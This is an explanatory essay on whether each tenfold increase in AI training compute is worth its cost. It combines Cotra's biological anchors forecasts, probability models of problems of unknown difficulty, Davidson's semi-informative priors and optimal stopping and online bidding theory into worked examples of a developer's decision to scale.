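# Expected payoff per additional order of magnitude of training compute

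## Training compute, transformative AI and the bet on a larger run

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers of the largest models have increased it by many orders of magnitude since 2010. Nobody knows how much would be enough to train a system that transforms the economy, and published estimates differ by many orders of magnitude. A company that pays for a training run ten times larger than any before it is therefore buying a chance, possibly a small one, of producing such a system. Whether the run is worth paying for depends on that chance, the value of success and the cost of the run.

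Nearly all leading AI models are neural networks, which compute their outputs through long sequences of multiplications and additions that depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, computers feed the network many examples, compare its output with the desired output, and shift each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this a huge number of times, often for weeks or months on thousands of chips. Afterwards the developer can copy the finished model and run it for as many users as its hardware allows. The run is a bet because the developer spends most of the money for it before anyone has used the model.

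Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses FLOP for the total work in a run and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) for the speed of the hardware. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that led the field in 2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Google's PaLM, from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴. Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. PaLM used about eight times the compute of GPT-3, which is 0.9 OOMs more. On any given date, a run one OOM larger costs about ten times as much with the same chips and methods.

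Transformative AI (TAI) means AI whose effect on the economy would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put this in numbers in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan: economic growth becomes ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Growth would rise from just under 3% a year to about 32%. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, by Rose Hadshar, reports a survey that used a lower threshold, a single year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by 15%.

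All these definitions concern a system's effects and leave its design open. For her calculations, Cotra uses a narrower stand-in, the "transformative model", which is a single trained model that would bring about the change if many copies were deployed across the economy. She told Filan that it could lack some abilities that people have and be superhuman in other areas. She also acknowledged that the stand-in could mislead in either direction, since a set of specialised systems might transform the economy before any single model could, or a shortage of data might delay a model whose compute somebody could already afford.

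### The four parts of Cotra's framework

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) compares the compute that a transformative model would need with the compute that some developer could afford. The probability that the model is affordable in a given year is the probability that the first amount is smaller than the second. Compute is convenient to forecast because, unlike data and algorithms, it has a standard unit. Epoch AI adds a historical reason to focus on compute, noting that several designs that succeeded in the 2010s were decades old and became competitive only once researchers had more compute to run them on.

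The compute requirement is the amount of training compute that would suffice for transformative AI with a given year's methods. Cotra estimates it for the methods of 2020. She treats the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and derives several estimates from it, which she calls "anchors". The anchors she weights most heavily use the formula training FLOP = F × H × KPᵅ. F is the number of operations the model performs to process as much data as a person takes in in one second. Her central value for F is 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain. H, the effective horizon, is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. KPᵅ is the number of such horizons needed to train a model with P parameters. Cotra found any value of H from one second to several years plausible and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. Across all the anchors,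 her estimate spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

Algorithmic progress lowers the compute requirement over time. Cotra started from a finding that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving, every two to three and a half years, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that does not yet exist. She had spent less time on this part than on any other, and it turned out to be the weakest. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, puts her assumption at roughly 30% a year against measured progress of about threefold a year. The usual measure for combining this gain with hardware is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year.

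The price of compute falls as chips improve. In Cotra's model, it halves every two and a half years and levels off after falling by about six orders of magnitude. In a 2022 revision, she expected a dollar to buy 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025, so $1 billion would buy a run of 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Hadshar notes that Cotra considered her price forecasts the least robust numbers in her report, especially after 2040.

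Willingness to spend is the most that any actor would pay for the compute of a single training run. It is the only one of the four parts that a developer chooses, and a developer can choose badly. The other three describe how much compute is needed, what researchers discover and what chipmakers achieve.

The effective compute a developer can afford is the product of dollars spent, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic gain, so the orders of magnitude (OOMs) from each add. On Cotra's inputs, with spending that doubles every two and a half years, a decade adds about 1.2 OOMs from cheaper chips, another 1.2 from higher spending, and between 0.9 and 1.5 from better algorithms. Only about one in three tenfold increases over that decade would therefore require ten times the money, and the rest would come from waiting. With algorithmic progress of threefold a year, algorithms alone add close to five OOMs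 in a decade, so much more of the growth requires no extra spending. A developer deciding today gets none of those future gains, so ten times the compute still costs ten times as much.

### The spending path and its ceiling

Cotra estimated that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion. Around 2020 the most expensive published run, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, had cost about $1 million, so her estimate required spending to double every six months for five years. She thought this was consistent with the recent pace and with what companies such as Google could afford. She expected slower growth after 2025. The text of her report gives a doubling time of about two years up to 2040, but her best-guess model uses two and a half.

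The gap is smaller than it looks, because Cotra rounded her doubling time down to two years. She worked backwards from 2040, in passages that Hadshar reproduces. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash. Large technology companies had market values of about ten times their cash, and Cotra guessed that such a company could borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for a project of this kind. That made a project of hundreds of billions of dollars conceivable by 2040, with about $100 billion of it for the final run. Growing from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years takes a doubling every 2.3 years. Her $100 billion target lies between the roughly $180 billion that an exact two-year doubling gives in 2040 and the $64 billion that a doubling every two and a half years gives.

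Cotra capped long-run spending on a single training run at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which she assumed would grow by 3% a year. She based the cap on two American megaprojects, the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP spread over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. A transformative model would probably be worth more than either, so she allowed for a project that takes 1% of GDP in each of five years. If the final run accounts for a fifth of the project, it costs 1% of one year's GDP. For the United States in 2020 that was roughly $210 billion, so higher spending alone could add only about 2.3 OOMs of compute to Cotra's starting point of a $1 billion run.

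The amount of compute such a budget could buy depends on how much hardware exists. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that an American project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027 if it pooled private chips and spent a share of GDP similar to that of those two programmes at their peak. The estimate, which allows for limits on electric power, is more than 600,000 times the compute used to train GPT-3.

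Cotra's spending path looked aggressive to many forecasters. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests) expected the largest experiment of 2024 to cost $35 million. The group's forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending doubles only every 8.4 years. Many of the forecasters applied a modest multiplier to current costs, whereas Cotra worked back from what companies could afford. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model, the probability that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%, and slower spending growth was the largest single cause of the drop. The $35 million forecast was already wrong by 2023. Cotra's growth rate has held up far better; Astral Codex Ten judges that she came pretty close on willingness to spend.

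### What a rational firm would pay

A share of GDP is an odd basis for a company's budget, as a commenter on the draft pointed out. The companies likely to train such a model are multinational, and their fortunes may depend more on the world economy than on any national one. Cotra answered that she had considered using a share of world output, with a smaller percentage because coordination is weaker at world scale, but kept GDP because it offered more points of comparison. She also sketched a better method, which is to estimate the global surplus that a transformative model would create, the part the firm would capture as profit, and the size of the leading firm over time, and then "back out what a rational firm should be willing to invest". The 2020 report uses the GDP cap instead of that calculation.

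Suppose a training run costs C and has a probability p of producing a transformative model. A firm that cares only about this prize should pay for the run as long as p × s × V is greater than C, where V is the surplus the model would create and s is the share the firm would keep. V and s come from Cotra's recipe, and the size of the firm limits C. She did not mention p in the exchange. It has to come from the distribution over the compute requirement, and forecasters disagree about it more than about any other term.

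The commenter suspected that actual spending would be irrationally high, because the money might come from a founder's philanthropy or from an exploration budget that nobody expects to pay back on schedule. Cotra agreed that spending could differ from the rational amount but thought it more likely to be too low, because transformative AI could be more profitable than anything before it, while a company can spend only what it has or can raise.

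Rough numbers show why she might think so. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so growth of 32% instead of 3% would add about $30 trillion in the first year. A developer that kept 1% of this would receive $300 billion, more than Cotra's spending ceiling for a training run. If p were close to one, the firm's capital would limit its spending, rather than the value of the payoff, but this is much less clear if p is only a few percent.

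### Whose payoff, and the cost of what

A decision based on the surplus V can differ from one based on the developer's profit sV. Society's gain includes what users save, what other firms earn with the model and what faster research is worth to everyone, less any harm. Rivals, imitators and customers will take much of this gain, so a run can be worth its cost to society but not to the firm paying for it. A run can also be profitable but bad for society, because the developer does not bear all the damage its model might do. Cotra told Filan that Open Philanthropy took up the subject because the transition to transformative AI could be intensely bad as well as intensely good.

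A run that falls short of transformative AI still produces a model that people will pay to use. Cotra thought in 2020 that networks trained with techniques much like those of the day could automate, or make far more efficient, over 5% of economically valuable work, including customer service and routine programming. She also expected several companies to fund runs of a few hundred million dollars based on promising research and modest revenue. If sales cover the cost of a run, it is worth funding even when p is zero. A company's large training budget is therefore weak evidence that it believes in transformative AI, and the condition above, which counts only the prize, understates what a firm should pay.

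Costs need similar care. C in Cotra's spending path is the compute for one final training run. A whole project also pays for salaries, data and many smaller experiments, and Cotra expected the total to fall to between two and ten times the cost of the final run. Data centres cost even more, but they last for years and have many uses, including running finished models for customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which is not the cost of any single run. Industry totals are even further from the cost of one run, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had only about 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

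Which costs a developer counts can make a tenfold difference to the largest training run it can justify. If a project costs ten times as much as its final run, a developer that could barely justify a $10 billion run by counting only the final run's compute could justify only about a $1 billion run by counting the whole project.

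## Theory: the chance of success in each tenfold step

There are no past successes to count, so the probability p that a larger run will produce a transformative model has to be estimated from beliefs about how much compute is required. Most of the mathematics comes from a short theoretical model written with similar problems in mind, such as building a fusion reactor or proving a conjecture, where nobody knows how much work is needed.

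### A threshold of unknown size

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) assumes that each problem has a resource threshold D, where spending D solves the problem completely and spending any less achieves nothing. The model is for problems that need solving only once and have no close precedents, such as proving the Goldbach conjecture. It is not for projects like giving every child a laptop, which repeats a known task and whose cost planners could estimate fairly well in advance.

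For AI training, D is the compute requirement and z, the amount spent, is the size of the largest run so far. The fit is imperfect because Cotton-Barratt counts everything anyone has put into a problem, while a developer whose run of 10²⁶ FLOP falls short generally has to pay for a whole new run of 10²⁷. A tenfold step therefore costs about a tenth more than the difference between the two runs, which is too little to matter here.

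The model suits people who do not know even the order of magnitude of D. As a rough test, Cotton-Barratt suggests that they would give no more than a 30% probability to any range from X to 10X. Suppose that such a person is sure only that D lies between 10²⁶ and 10³⁶ FLOP (the limits are illustrative). If they gave equal probability to equal amounts of compute, which looks neutral, the range from 10³⁵ to 10³⁶ would get 90% of the probability because it contains 90% of the amounts. They would then be claiming to know the order of magnitude of D.

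A log-uniform distribution avoids this by giving equal probability to equal ratios, so each of the ten tenfold ranges gets 10%. Cotton-Barratt uses it only as an approximation, arguing that honest beliefs about the logarithm of D should form a smooth curve, probably with one peak, and that great uncertainty makes the curve wide. Any short stretch of a wide, smooth curve is nearly flat. The curve cannot be flat everywhere, because the total probability would then be infinite, so the approximation needs a lower limit x and an upper limit y.

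### What each step adds

On a scale of natural logarithms, the distribution is a box of width ln(y/x). Its area has to equal one, so its height is 1/ln(y/x). A run of size z succeeds if D is no greater than z, and the probability of that is the share of the box to the left of z:

P(success by z) = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

The base of the logarithm makes no difference. With limits of x = 10²⁶ and y = 10³⁶ FLOP, a run of 10²⁹ FLOP has a 3 in 10 chance of success. Going from z to 10z adds log(10)/log(y/x) to the chance. This amount doesn't depend on z, so every tenfold step between the limits adds the same 10 percentage points, and every doubling adds about three.

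The compute needed for those 10 points grows with z. The first step adds 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to the starting point, and the second adds another 9 × 10²⁷. One more FLOP at size z raises the chance of success by 1/(z ln(y/x)), the slope of the formula above. If each FLOP costs the same, the added chance per dollar falls as 1/z.

This slope is the chance as judged before any run has taken place. If every run up to size z has failed, D must be greater than z. The part of the box below z disappears and the rest, which held a probability of ln(y/z)/ln(y/x), has to grow until its area is one again. Dividing the slope by that probability gives the chance of success from one more unit after failure at z:

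1 / (z ln(y/z))

Failure therefore raises the chance of success a little, but the compute needed grows much faster. At 10²⁶ FLOP, a run 1% larger has about a 0.04% chance of success. After failure at every size up to 10³⁵, a run 1% larger has about a 0.43% chance, ten times as much, but that extra 1% takes a billion times as many FLOP. The chance per FLOP has therefore fallen by a factor of 100 million. The chance per FLOP rises again only when z is within a factor of 2.7 of y, and that rise results from the hard upper limit.

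The width of the box matters as much as its position. In the forum post *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, finm (2024) observes that the gain from a given proportional increase in effort is inversely proportional to the width of the uncertainty on a log scale. With 20 orders of magnitude between the limits instead of ten, each tenfold step adds 5% to the chance of success. Someone who replaces the distribution with a single best guess, such as 10³¹ FLOP, will think that the step reaching 10³¹ is certain to succeed and that every smaller run is worthless. finm worried mainly that this leads people to overestimate their chance of making the difference. In a comment under the post, Cotton-Barratt added that a point estimate can also make people too pessimistic, since they may overlook the possibility that the problem is easier than it looks when their best guess is out of reach.

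### How failure changes the next step

If success is equally likely to come at any of ten tenfold steps, the first step has a 1 in 10 chance of success. If it fails, nine equally likely steps remain, so the second has a 1 in 9 chance. The sixth has a 1 in 5 chance if the first five fail, and the tenth is certain to succeed if the first nine fail. The person therefore becomes more optimistic about the next run with each failure, which is odd unless they really do know that y is enough.

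Most people would leave some probability that no amount of compute is enough, perhaps because some other ingredient is missing. If they put this at 50% and divide the other 50% equally among the ten steps, the first step has a 5% chance of success. Nine failures eliminate 45 percentage points, leaving 55, so the tenth step has a chance of 5/55, or about 9%. The probability that compute will never be enough has meanwhile risen from 50% to about 91%. The failures make it more likely that success is impossible, which lowers the chance for the next step, but they also leave fewer steps at which success could occur, which raises it. In this example the two effects nearly cancel.

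A Pareto distribution also has no upper limit. Under it, the probability that D is greater than z is (x/z)^α, where the shape parameter α determines how quickly the tail thins out. The probability that D is greater than 10z, given that it is greater than z, is 10^(−α) for any z. The chance of success in the next tenfold step is therefore 1 − 10^(−α), however many steps have failed, and the chance from one more unit is α/z.

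Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, proposed this distribution for artificial general intelligence (AGI). They justified it with dimensional analysis, a connection to stable distributions (a family that keeps its shape when independent copies are added), and an argument from Laplace's rule of succession, which is explained below. The intuition behind the dimensional analysis is that someone with no idea of a problem's scale has no reason to treat the move from 1 to 10 differently from the move from 10 to 100. Their variable was time, and their target was a point before the arrival of AGI itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the work in *New Paper*, which compares that point to the moment when an aircraft starts taxiing to the runway, after which people would know roughly how much further there is to go.

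The chance of success in each tenfold step depends on α, which cannot be derived from ignorance alone. With α = 1, the chance is 90%, which is too high for anyone unsure of the order of magnitude. A 10% chance per step requires α to be about 0.046. Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating α from a very broad class of solved problems, but thinks that most people would find it easier to put a sensible upper limit on a box. The Pareto distribution also assumes that the problem is solvable, and that success is always a real possibility in the next moment, even when it is clearly not close.

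### Davidson's compute trials

A third approach lowers the estimated chance of success in the next step after each failure. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, asked in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) what someone should believe about AGI if they knew only how much effort researchers had put in without success. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost.

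He starts with Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace imagined someone who has seen the sun rise on N days and wants the probability that it will rise tomorrow. If each day is a trial with the same unknown probability of success, and every value of that probability is equally likely at the outset, the answer is (N + 1)/(N + 2). By the same rule, a project that has failed n times has a 1/(n + 2) chance of success on the next trial, which is 50% before any trials. If each year of AI research is a trial, the rule implies that the field's founders in 1956 should have expected a 91% chance of AGI within ten years.

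Davidson replaces the 50% with a first-trial probability of 1/N, which expresses how hard the task looked before anyone tried. A second input, the number of virtual successes v, controls how fast that opinion changes. It is as if the person had already seen v successes in v × N imaginary trials. After n real failures, the chance on the next trial is

1 / (N + n/v)

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example in which the first trial has a 1/100 chance of success. After 100 failures, the chance falls to 1/200 with one virtual success but only to 1/110 with ten, because having more virtual successes means starting with much more confidence in the original figure. Davidson prefers to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual success. With 0.1, the chance would fall to 1/1,100, which he considers far too large a drop after failures that were not very surprising.

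A trial can be a year or a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system. About 231 such increases multiply compute by ten. Davidson uses percentages because equal absolute increases would not express uncertainty about the order of magnitude. He also offers a toy model in which the growth of AI technology A is proportional to A^φ times the growth of compute C, with φ less than one. In the solution, A is proportional to a power of C, so every 1% increase in compute raises A by a fixed percentage.

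With one virtual success and after n failures, the chance that at least one of the next 231 trials (one tenfold step) succeeds is 231/(N + n − 1 + 231). If N is 2,080, the chance is 1 in 10 for the first step and, if all earlier steps fail, 1 in 11 for the second, 1 in 12 for the third and 1 in 19 for the tenth. Under the log-uniform box, the chance also starts at 1 in 10 but rises with each failed step.

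The table gives the chance that each step succeeds if all earlier steps have failed. The last column gives the chance, as judged before the first step, that at least one of the ten steps succeeds.

| Belief about the compute requirement | 1st step | 5th step | 10th step | Any of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equally likely steps | 10% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with 50% that no amount suffices | 5% | 6% | 9% | 50% |
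| Pareto, α = 0.046 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65% |
| Davidson's rule, 1 virtual success | 10% | 7% | 5% | 53% |
| Davidson's rule, 0.5 virtual successes | 10% | 6% | 4% | 45% |

Whether failure should make a developer more or less hopeful about the next step depends mainly on whether there is good reason to believe in an upper limit on the compute needed. Davidson says his own rule handles such limits badly. If someone rules out success below 10²⁰ FLOP and is 90% sure of it by 10⁴⁰, the rule puts more than half of the probability below 10²³, because its tail is so long that it can reach 90% only by concentrating probability at the low end. He recommends a log-uniform distribution in that case.

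He tried one himself, from 10²¹ FLOP (roughly enough to run a brain-sized model for two weeks of debugging) to 10⁴¹ FLOP (Cotra's estimate of the computation done by evolution). With 20% set aside for the chance that more is required, each of the 20 steps gets 4%. If every run up to 10²⁶ FLOP has failed, the next step has a 5% chance. Davidson's rule, with the same starting point, one virtual success and even odds of success by 10⁴¹ FLOP, gives the next step about 3.8%. Failures raise the chance for the next step under the first approach and lower it under Davidson's rule, but after five failed steps the two estimates are still close. The difference becomes important only much further up the scale.

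### The arbitrary first trial

The obvious objection to this method is that AI research had no first trial. A commenter on the LessWrong edition of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* argued that the idea of a first trial is too vague to have a sensible probability, let alone one that should influence all later trials. The commenter also found it absurd to give every trial the same chance of success.

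Part of this complaint concerns the size of a trial, and Davidson has a good answer to it. Laplace's rule is sensitive to trial size because it gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, however short the trial is. Its chance of AGI in the first ten years is 91% with one-year trials, 83% with two-year trials and more than 99% with one-month trials. Davidson instead chooses the first-trial probability to match a judgement about a longer period. If the first tenfold step should have a 10% chance of success, trials of 0.1% more compute need a first-trial probability about a tenth as large as trials of 1% do, and the forecasts for later steps stay the same. His own calculations use increases of 0.01%.

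The starting date is harder to defend. Davidson compares one version that counts from a dollar's worth of compute in 1956 with another that counts from 10²¹ FLOP. The first gives even odds of AGI by 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much computation as a brain performs in 30 years, and the second gives even odds only by 10⁴¹. Yet the second, which makes the task look far harder, gives the higher probability of AGI by 2036. It gives 13% against 9% if the largest run costs $100 million by then, and 22% against 16% if it costs $100 billion. The early start counts about 4,100 failed trials, because the compute in the largest run grew by nearly 18 orders of magnitude between 1956 and GPT-3, while the late start counts fewer than 600.

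With one virtual success, Davidson's formula depends only on the sum N + n. Someone who started at 1/10 and has seen ten failures holds the same beliefs as someone who starts today at 1/20, and will react identically to whatever happens next. A developer can therefore ignore history and estimate directly how likely the next tenfold step is to succeed. This removes the need to choose an arbitrary start date, but the estimate is still a judgement, and Davidson calls his own inputs highly subjective.

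In response to the complaint about constant chances, one participant in the *Grokking* thread pointed out that Thomas Edison tested thousands of plant fibres as filaments, each with a similar chance of working. The critic replied that inventors in ancient Greece would have had no chance at all, and that Edison's tests came at the end of nearly a century of work on electric lighting. Both points are fair. A constant chance can describe a short period in which the prerequisites are in place, but not the whole history of an invention.

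Davidson relaxes the assumption in models where AGI requires several achievements, made either independently or in sequence. The chance per trial then starts very low, rises to a peak and slowly declines. If these models have the same total chance over the first century as the simple model, they agree with it to within a factor of two after about 50 years. He also argues that the trials need not be taken literally, since the formula can directly describe beliefs about the total compute required.

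### Missing pieces, lower bounds and humps

Davidson's models agree only because they do not specify how many achievements are still missing. If three independent ones remain after 64 years of failure, and Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance within the next 16 years, the chance of completing all three is 0.8%. A model with a single compute threshold leaves out the possibility that several achievements are needed. Someone who believes that transformative AI also needs two unrelated discoveries would need to apply the formulas to compute alone, then multiply the result by the chance that both discoveries arrive in time.

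The sharpness of the threshold matters less. Cotton-Barratt concedes that resources differ in quality and that a project can be lucky or unlucky, but expects this to change little. That seems right for a wide distribution. Suppose the odds of success climbed from slim to near certain over one order of magnitude around D, instead of jumping at D. With a uniform distribution over ten steps, the middle steps would still add 10% each, and only those near the ends would change. A failed run would be weaker evidence, though, because a second attempt at the same size might work. Updating on a failed run also assumes that people would recognise success. Since transformative AI is defined by its effect on the economy, years could pass before anyone knew that a run had crossed the threshold, and a developer might pay for the next step in the meantime.

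A known lower bound can make the chances of success even less equal across steps. Cotton-Barratt considers a task that combines a predictable part with a part of unknown difficulty, and notes that beliefs about the total may cluster just above the predictable part. For example, any transformative model might need 10²⁶ FLOP for routine training plus an unknown amount, log-uniform between 10²¹ and 10³¹. Half of the time, the unknown part is smaller than the routine part, so the total is less than 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The first doubling above the bound then has a 50% chance of success, compared with about 3% for a doubling in the ten-step box. An upper bound can cause a similar spike at the other end if there is a slow method that is sure to work.

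Cotton-Barratt's realistic belief curve has a peak, and the flat distribution is wrong by up to about a factor of two in its central range and by more towards the ends. With a bell curve centred on the same ten steps and a standard deviation of 2.5 orders of magnitude, the first step has only a 3% chance of success. If the first four steps fail, the fifth has a 24% chance, about seven times as high. A developer on the rising side of the peak therefore has reason to expect more from the next step than from the last one, but the fifth step takes 10,000 times as much compute as the first.

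Each step costs ten times as much as the one before, so its chance of success must be ten times as high to keep the chance per dollar the same. Anyone who passes the 30% test and gives the next step at least a 3% chance cannot, on their current beliefs, expect the step after it to be better value. But someone who thinks the next step is almost hopeless and the one after it is quite promising should skip the next step.

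## Theory: when the next step stops being worth its cost

Training costs usually rise much faster than the chance of success, so a developer that keeps scaling up will eventually reach a run that costs more than it can be expected to return. That point depends on both the chance of success and how much success is worth.

### The rule and a worked example

The test for a single run, that its chance of success times the prize should exceed its cost, also works for a climb in tenfold steps. After each failure, the developer applies it to the next run, with p now the conditional chance of success:

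pV > C

Here V is the value of the prize to the decision-maker, which for a firm is only its own share. C is the full cost of the next run, minus any revenue the run would earn even if it fell short. C excludes the cost of earlier runs because the developer can't recover that money.

The marginal return on the step is pV divided by C. The stopping point is the largest run with a marginal return of at least one.

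In this example, a developer's $1 billion training run has just failed. The developer believes that one of the next ten tenfold increases in compute will succeed, that each is equally likely to do so, and that success is worth $10 trillion. For now, the example assumes that the price of compute stays the same.

| Next run | Chance if all earlier runs fail | Expected gain | Marginal return |
|---|---|---|---|
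| $10 billion | 1 in 10 | $1 trillion | 100 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 9 | $1.1 trillion | 11 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 8 | $1.25 trillion | 1.25 |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 7 | $1.4 trillion | 0.14 |

The runs at $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion are worth their cost, but the $10 trillion run is not. It costs as much as the prize, so it would break even only if success were certain.

The plan to stop after the $1 trillion run has a 30% chance of success. The developer always pays for the $10 billion run, and it has a 90% chance of needing the $100 billion run and an 80% chance of needing the $1 trillion run. Its expected spending is $10 billion + $90 billion + $800 billion = $900 billion, for an expected gain of $3 trillion. It also has a 70% chance of spending $1.11 trillion and winning nothing.

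The whole plan returns 3.3 times its cost, but the last step returns only 1.25 times. Most of the plan's value comes from the two cheap runs, so the overall return can be high even if the last step loses money. If the prize were $50 trillion, a plan that included the $10 trillion run would return about 2.5 times its cost overall. The $10 trillion run would return only 71 cents on the dollar, so the developer would do better without it.

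### What moves the stopping point

If the prize is ten times as large, at $100 trillion, the $10 trillion run becomes worthwhile, but the $100 trillion run still does not. Adding the $10 trillion run raises the developer's chance of success from 30% to 40% and its expected spending almost ninefold, from $900 billion to $7.9 trillion.

The stopping point is not very sensitive to the size of the prize. With ten equally likely steps, it is the same for any prize between $8 trillion and $70 trillion. This helps because nobody can value transformative AI to within a factor of two. But the $10 trillion in the example is near the bottom of that range, and a developer that expected $7 trillion would stop at $100 billion.

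Beliefs about the compute requirement matter in a similar way. With twenty equally likely steps instead of ten, the chances of success at the first three steps are 1 in 20, 1 in 19 and 1 in 18. The $1 trillion run then has an expected gain of only $560 billion, so the developer stops one step earlier, with a 10% chance of success overall. Expected spending falls to $105 billion for an expected gain of $1 trillion, an average return of 9.5. This developer has a lower chance of success at each step than the first one, but a much higher average return because it stops before the $1 trillion run.

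Doubt about whether compute is enough has the same effect. With ten steps and a 50% chance that no amount of compute is enough, as in the previous section's example, the chances of success at the first three steps are the same as with twenty steps, so the developer should also stop at $100 billion.

In an essay on the value of working on such problems, Cotton-Barratt points out that the estimated value depends only on the logarithm of a guess about how much more work a problem might need. A wrong guess will rarely change the estimate by more than about a factor of ten. A factor of ten is one step on the scale used here, though that step may cost $1 trillion.

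### Why one step ahead is usually enough

Although the rule considers only the next run, in the example it is never worth taking a poor step to reach better ones. Suppose a plan continues past the stopping point. Its last run loses money on average, so dropping that run improves the plan. If the new last run is also past the stopping point, dropping it improves the plan again. The developer can repeat this until the plan ends at the stopping point.

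This is a case of a general theorem. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter by the statistician Thomas Ferguson, defines the one-stage look-ahead rule, which is to stop as soon as doing so is at least as good as continuing for exactly one more stage. Continuing is always right when one more stage looks worthwhile, but stopping when it doesn't is sure to be right only if the problem is "monotone", which means that once one more stage looks bad, it will look bad at every later stage whatever happens in between. Ferguson proves by backward induction that the rule is optimal for monotone problems with any finite number of stages. *Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems* (2026) calls the result a cornerstone of the theory for infinite horizons too, under a further condition on the rewards.

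Another of Ferguson's examples shows why such a condition is necessary. The payoff for stopping falls with each stage, from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 and so on, but someone who never stops receives 2. Someone who looks only one stage ahead would stop at once, though the best choice is to continue forever. The developer can't face this problem, because a run that costs more than the prize can't pay for itself, so there are only a few steps to consider.

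If the conditional chance rises by less than a factor of ten from each step to the next, the marginal return falls at every step, so the scaling problem is monotone. With ten equally likely steps, the largest rise is a doubling, from 1 in 2 to certainty at the last step. Even under the bell curve from the previous section, the chance rises slowly enough. It starts at 3% and reaches about 11% at the third step, so the $1 trillion run is barely worth its cost and the stopping point does not change.

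Looking only one stage ahead can fail when there is a steep hump. Ferguson gives the example of a person who receives 1 for stopping now, 0 after one stage, 2 after two stages and 0 after that. A person who looks one stage ahead takes the 1 and misses the 2. Similarly, a developer with a $10 trillion prize might face a $10 billion run with a 0.05% chance of success, followed by a $100 billion run with a 20% chance. The first run fails the test because its expected gain is $5 billion, less than its cost, but the second has an expected gain of $2 trillion.

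The chapter credits A. Biesterfeld with a simple repair, which is to compare stopping now with stopping at any fixed later time. The developer can do even better by going straight to the $100 billion run and saving the $10 billion. To rule out this kind of mistake, it has to apply the test to every larger run it could afford, not just the next one.

### Climbing or jumping

The developer in the main example might also consider skipping two steps and going straight to $1 trillion. The chance of success is 30%, the same as for climbing, but the developer spends $1 trillion for certain. Climbing costs $10 billion with a probability of 10%, $110 billion with another 10%, and $1.11 trillion with the remaining 80%. Its average cost is $900 billion, only $100 billion less than going straight to $1 trillion.

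The saving is small because a cheap run helps only when it succeeds. A run that costs a tenth as much as the next one lowers expected spending only if it has more than a 10% chance of making the next one unnecessary. The $10 billion run has exactly that chance, so leaving it out would not change expected spending. With twenty equally likely steps, its chance is only 5%, and the developer would save $5 billion on average by starting at $100 billion. The case for taking every step weakens as each step becomes less likely to succeed.

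Jumping also saves time. If every run takes a year, the jump brings success forward by one year if the $100 billion run would have been enough, and by two years if only the $1 trillion run is. Each case has a 10% chance, so the expected saving is 0.3 years. That is worth the extra $100 billion if getting transformative AI a year earlier is worth more than about $330 billion. This assumes that engineers could carry out a $1 trillion run without having practised on anything larger than $1 billion, which seems doubtful.

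### How large a step should be

Tenfold steps are easy to count, but a developer could also double or quadruple the compute from one run to the next. Computer scientists study this choice as the "online bidding" problem, in which a player submits rising bids until one reaches an unknown threshold, then pays the sum of all the bids. *The Pareto Frontier of Randomized Learning-Augmented Online Bidding* (Degryse, Zaakour and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduler that keeps raising the time allowed for a computing job until the job finishes. Failed training runs fit the problem well because a developer pays for each in full.

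The benchmark is a single bid equal to the threshold, which is what the player would have paid if they had known it. If the player doubles each bid, the worst case is that one falls just short and the next is nearly twice the threshold. The earlier bids add up to almost the same amount, so the total is nearly four times the threshold. *Oblivious Medians via Online Bidding* (Chrobak, Kenyon and colleagues) shows that no fixed sequence of bids can guarantee a lower ratio. To keep the ratio below four, the player would have to make each increase smaller than the last until the running total started to fall, which is impossible.

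The player can lower the expected cost by multiplying the whole sequence of bids by a random factor before starting, so that no threshold is especially bad. The best strategy then makes each bid e (about 2.72) times the previous one, and the expected cost is e times the threshold. Chrobak and colleagues proved that no strategy can guarantee a lower multiple.

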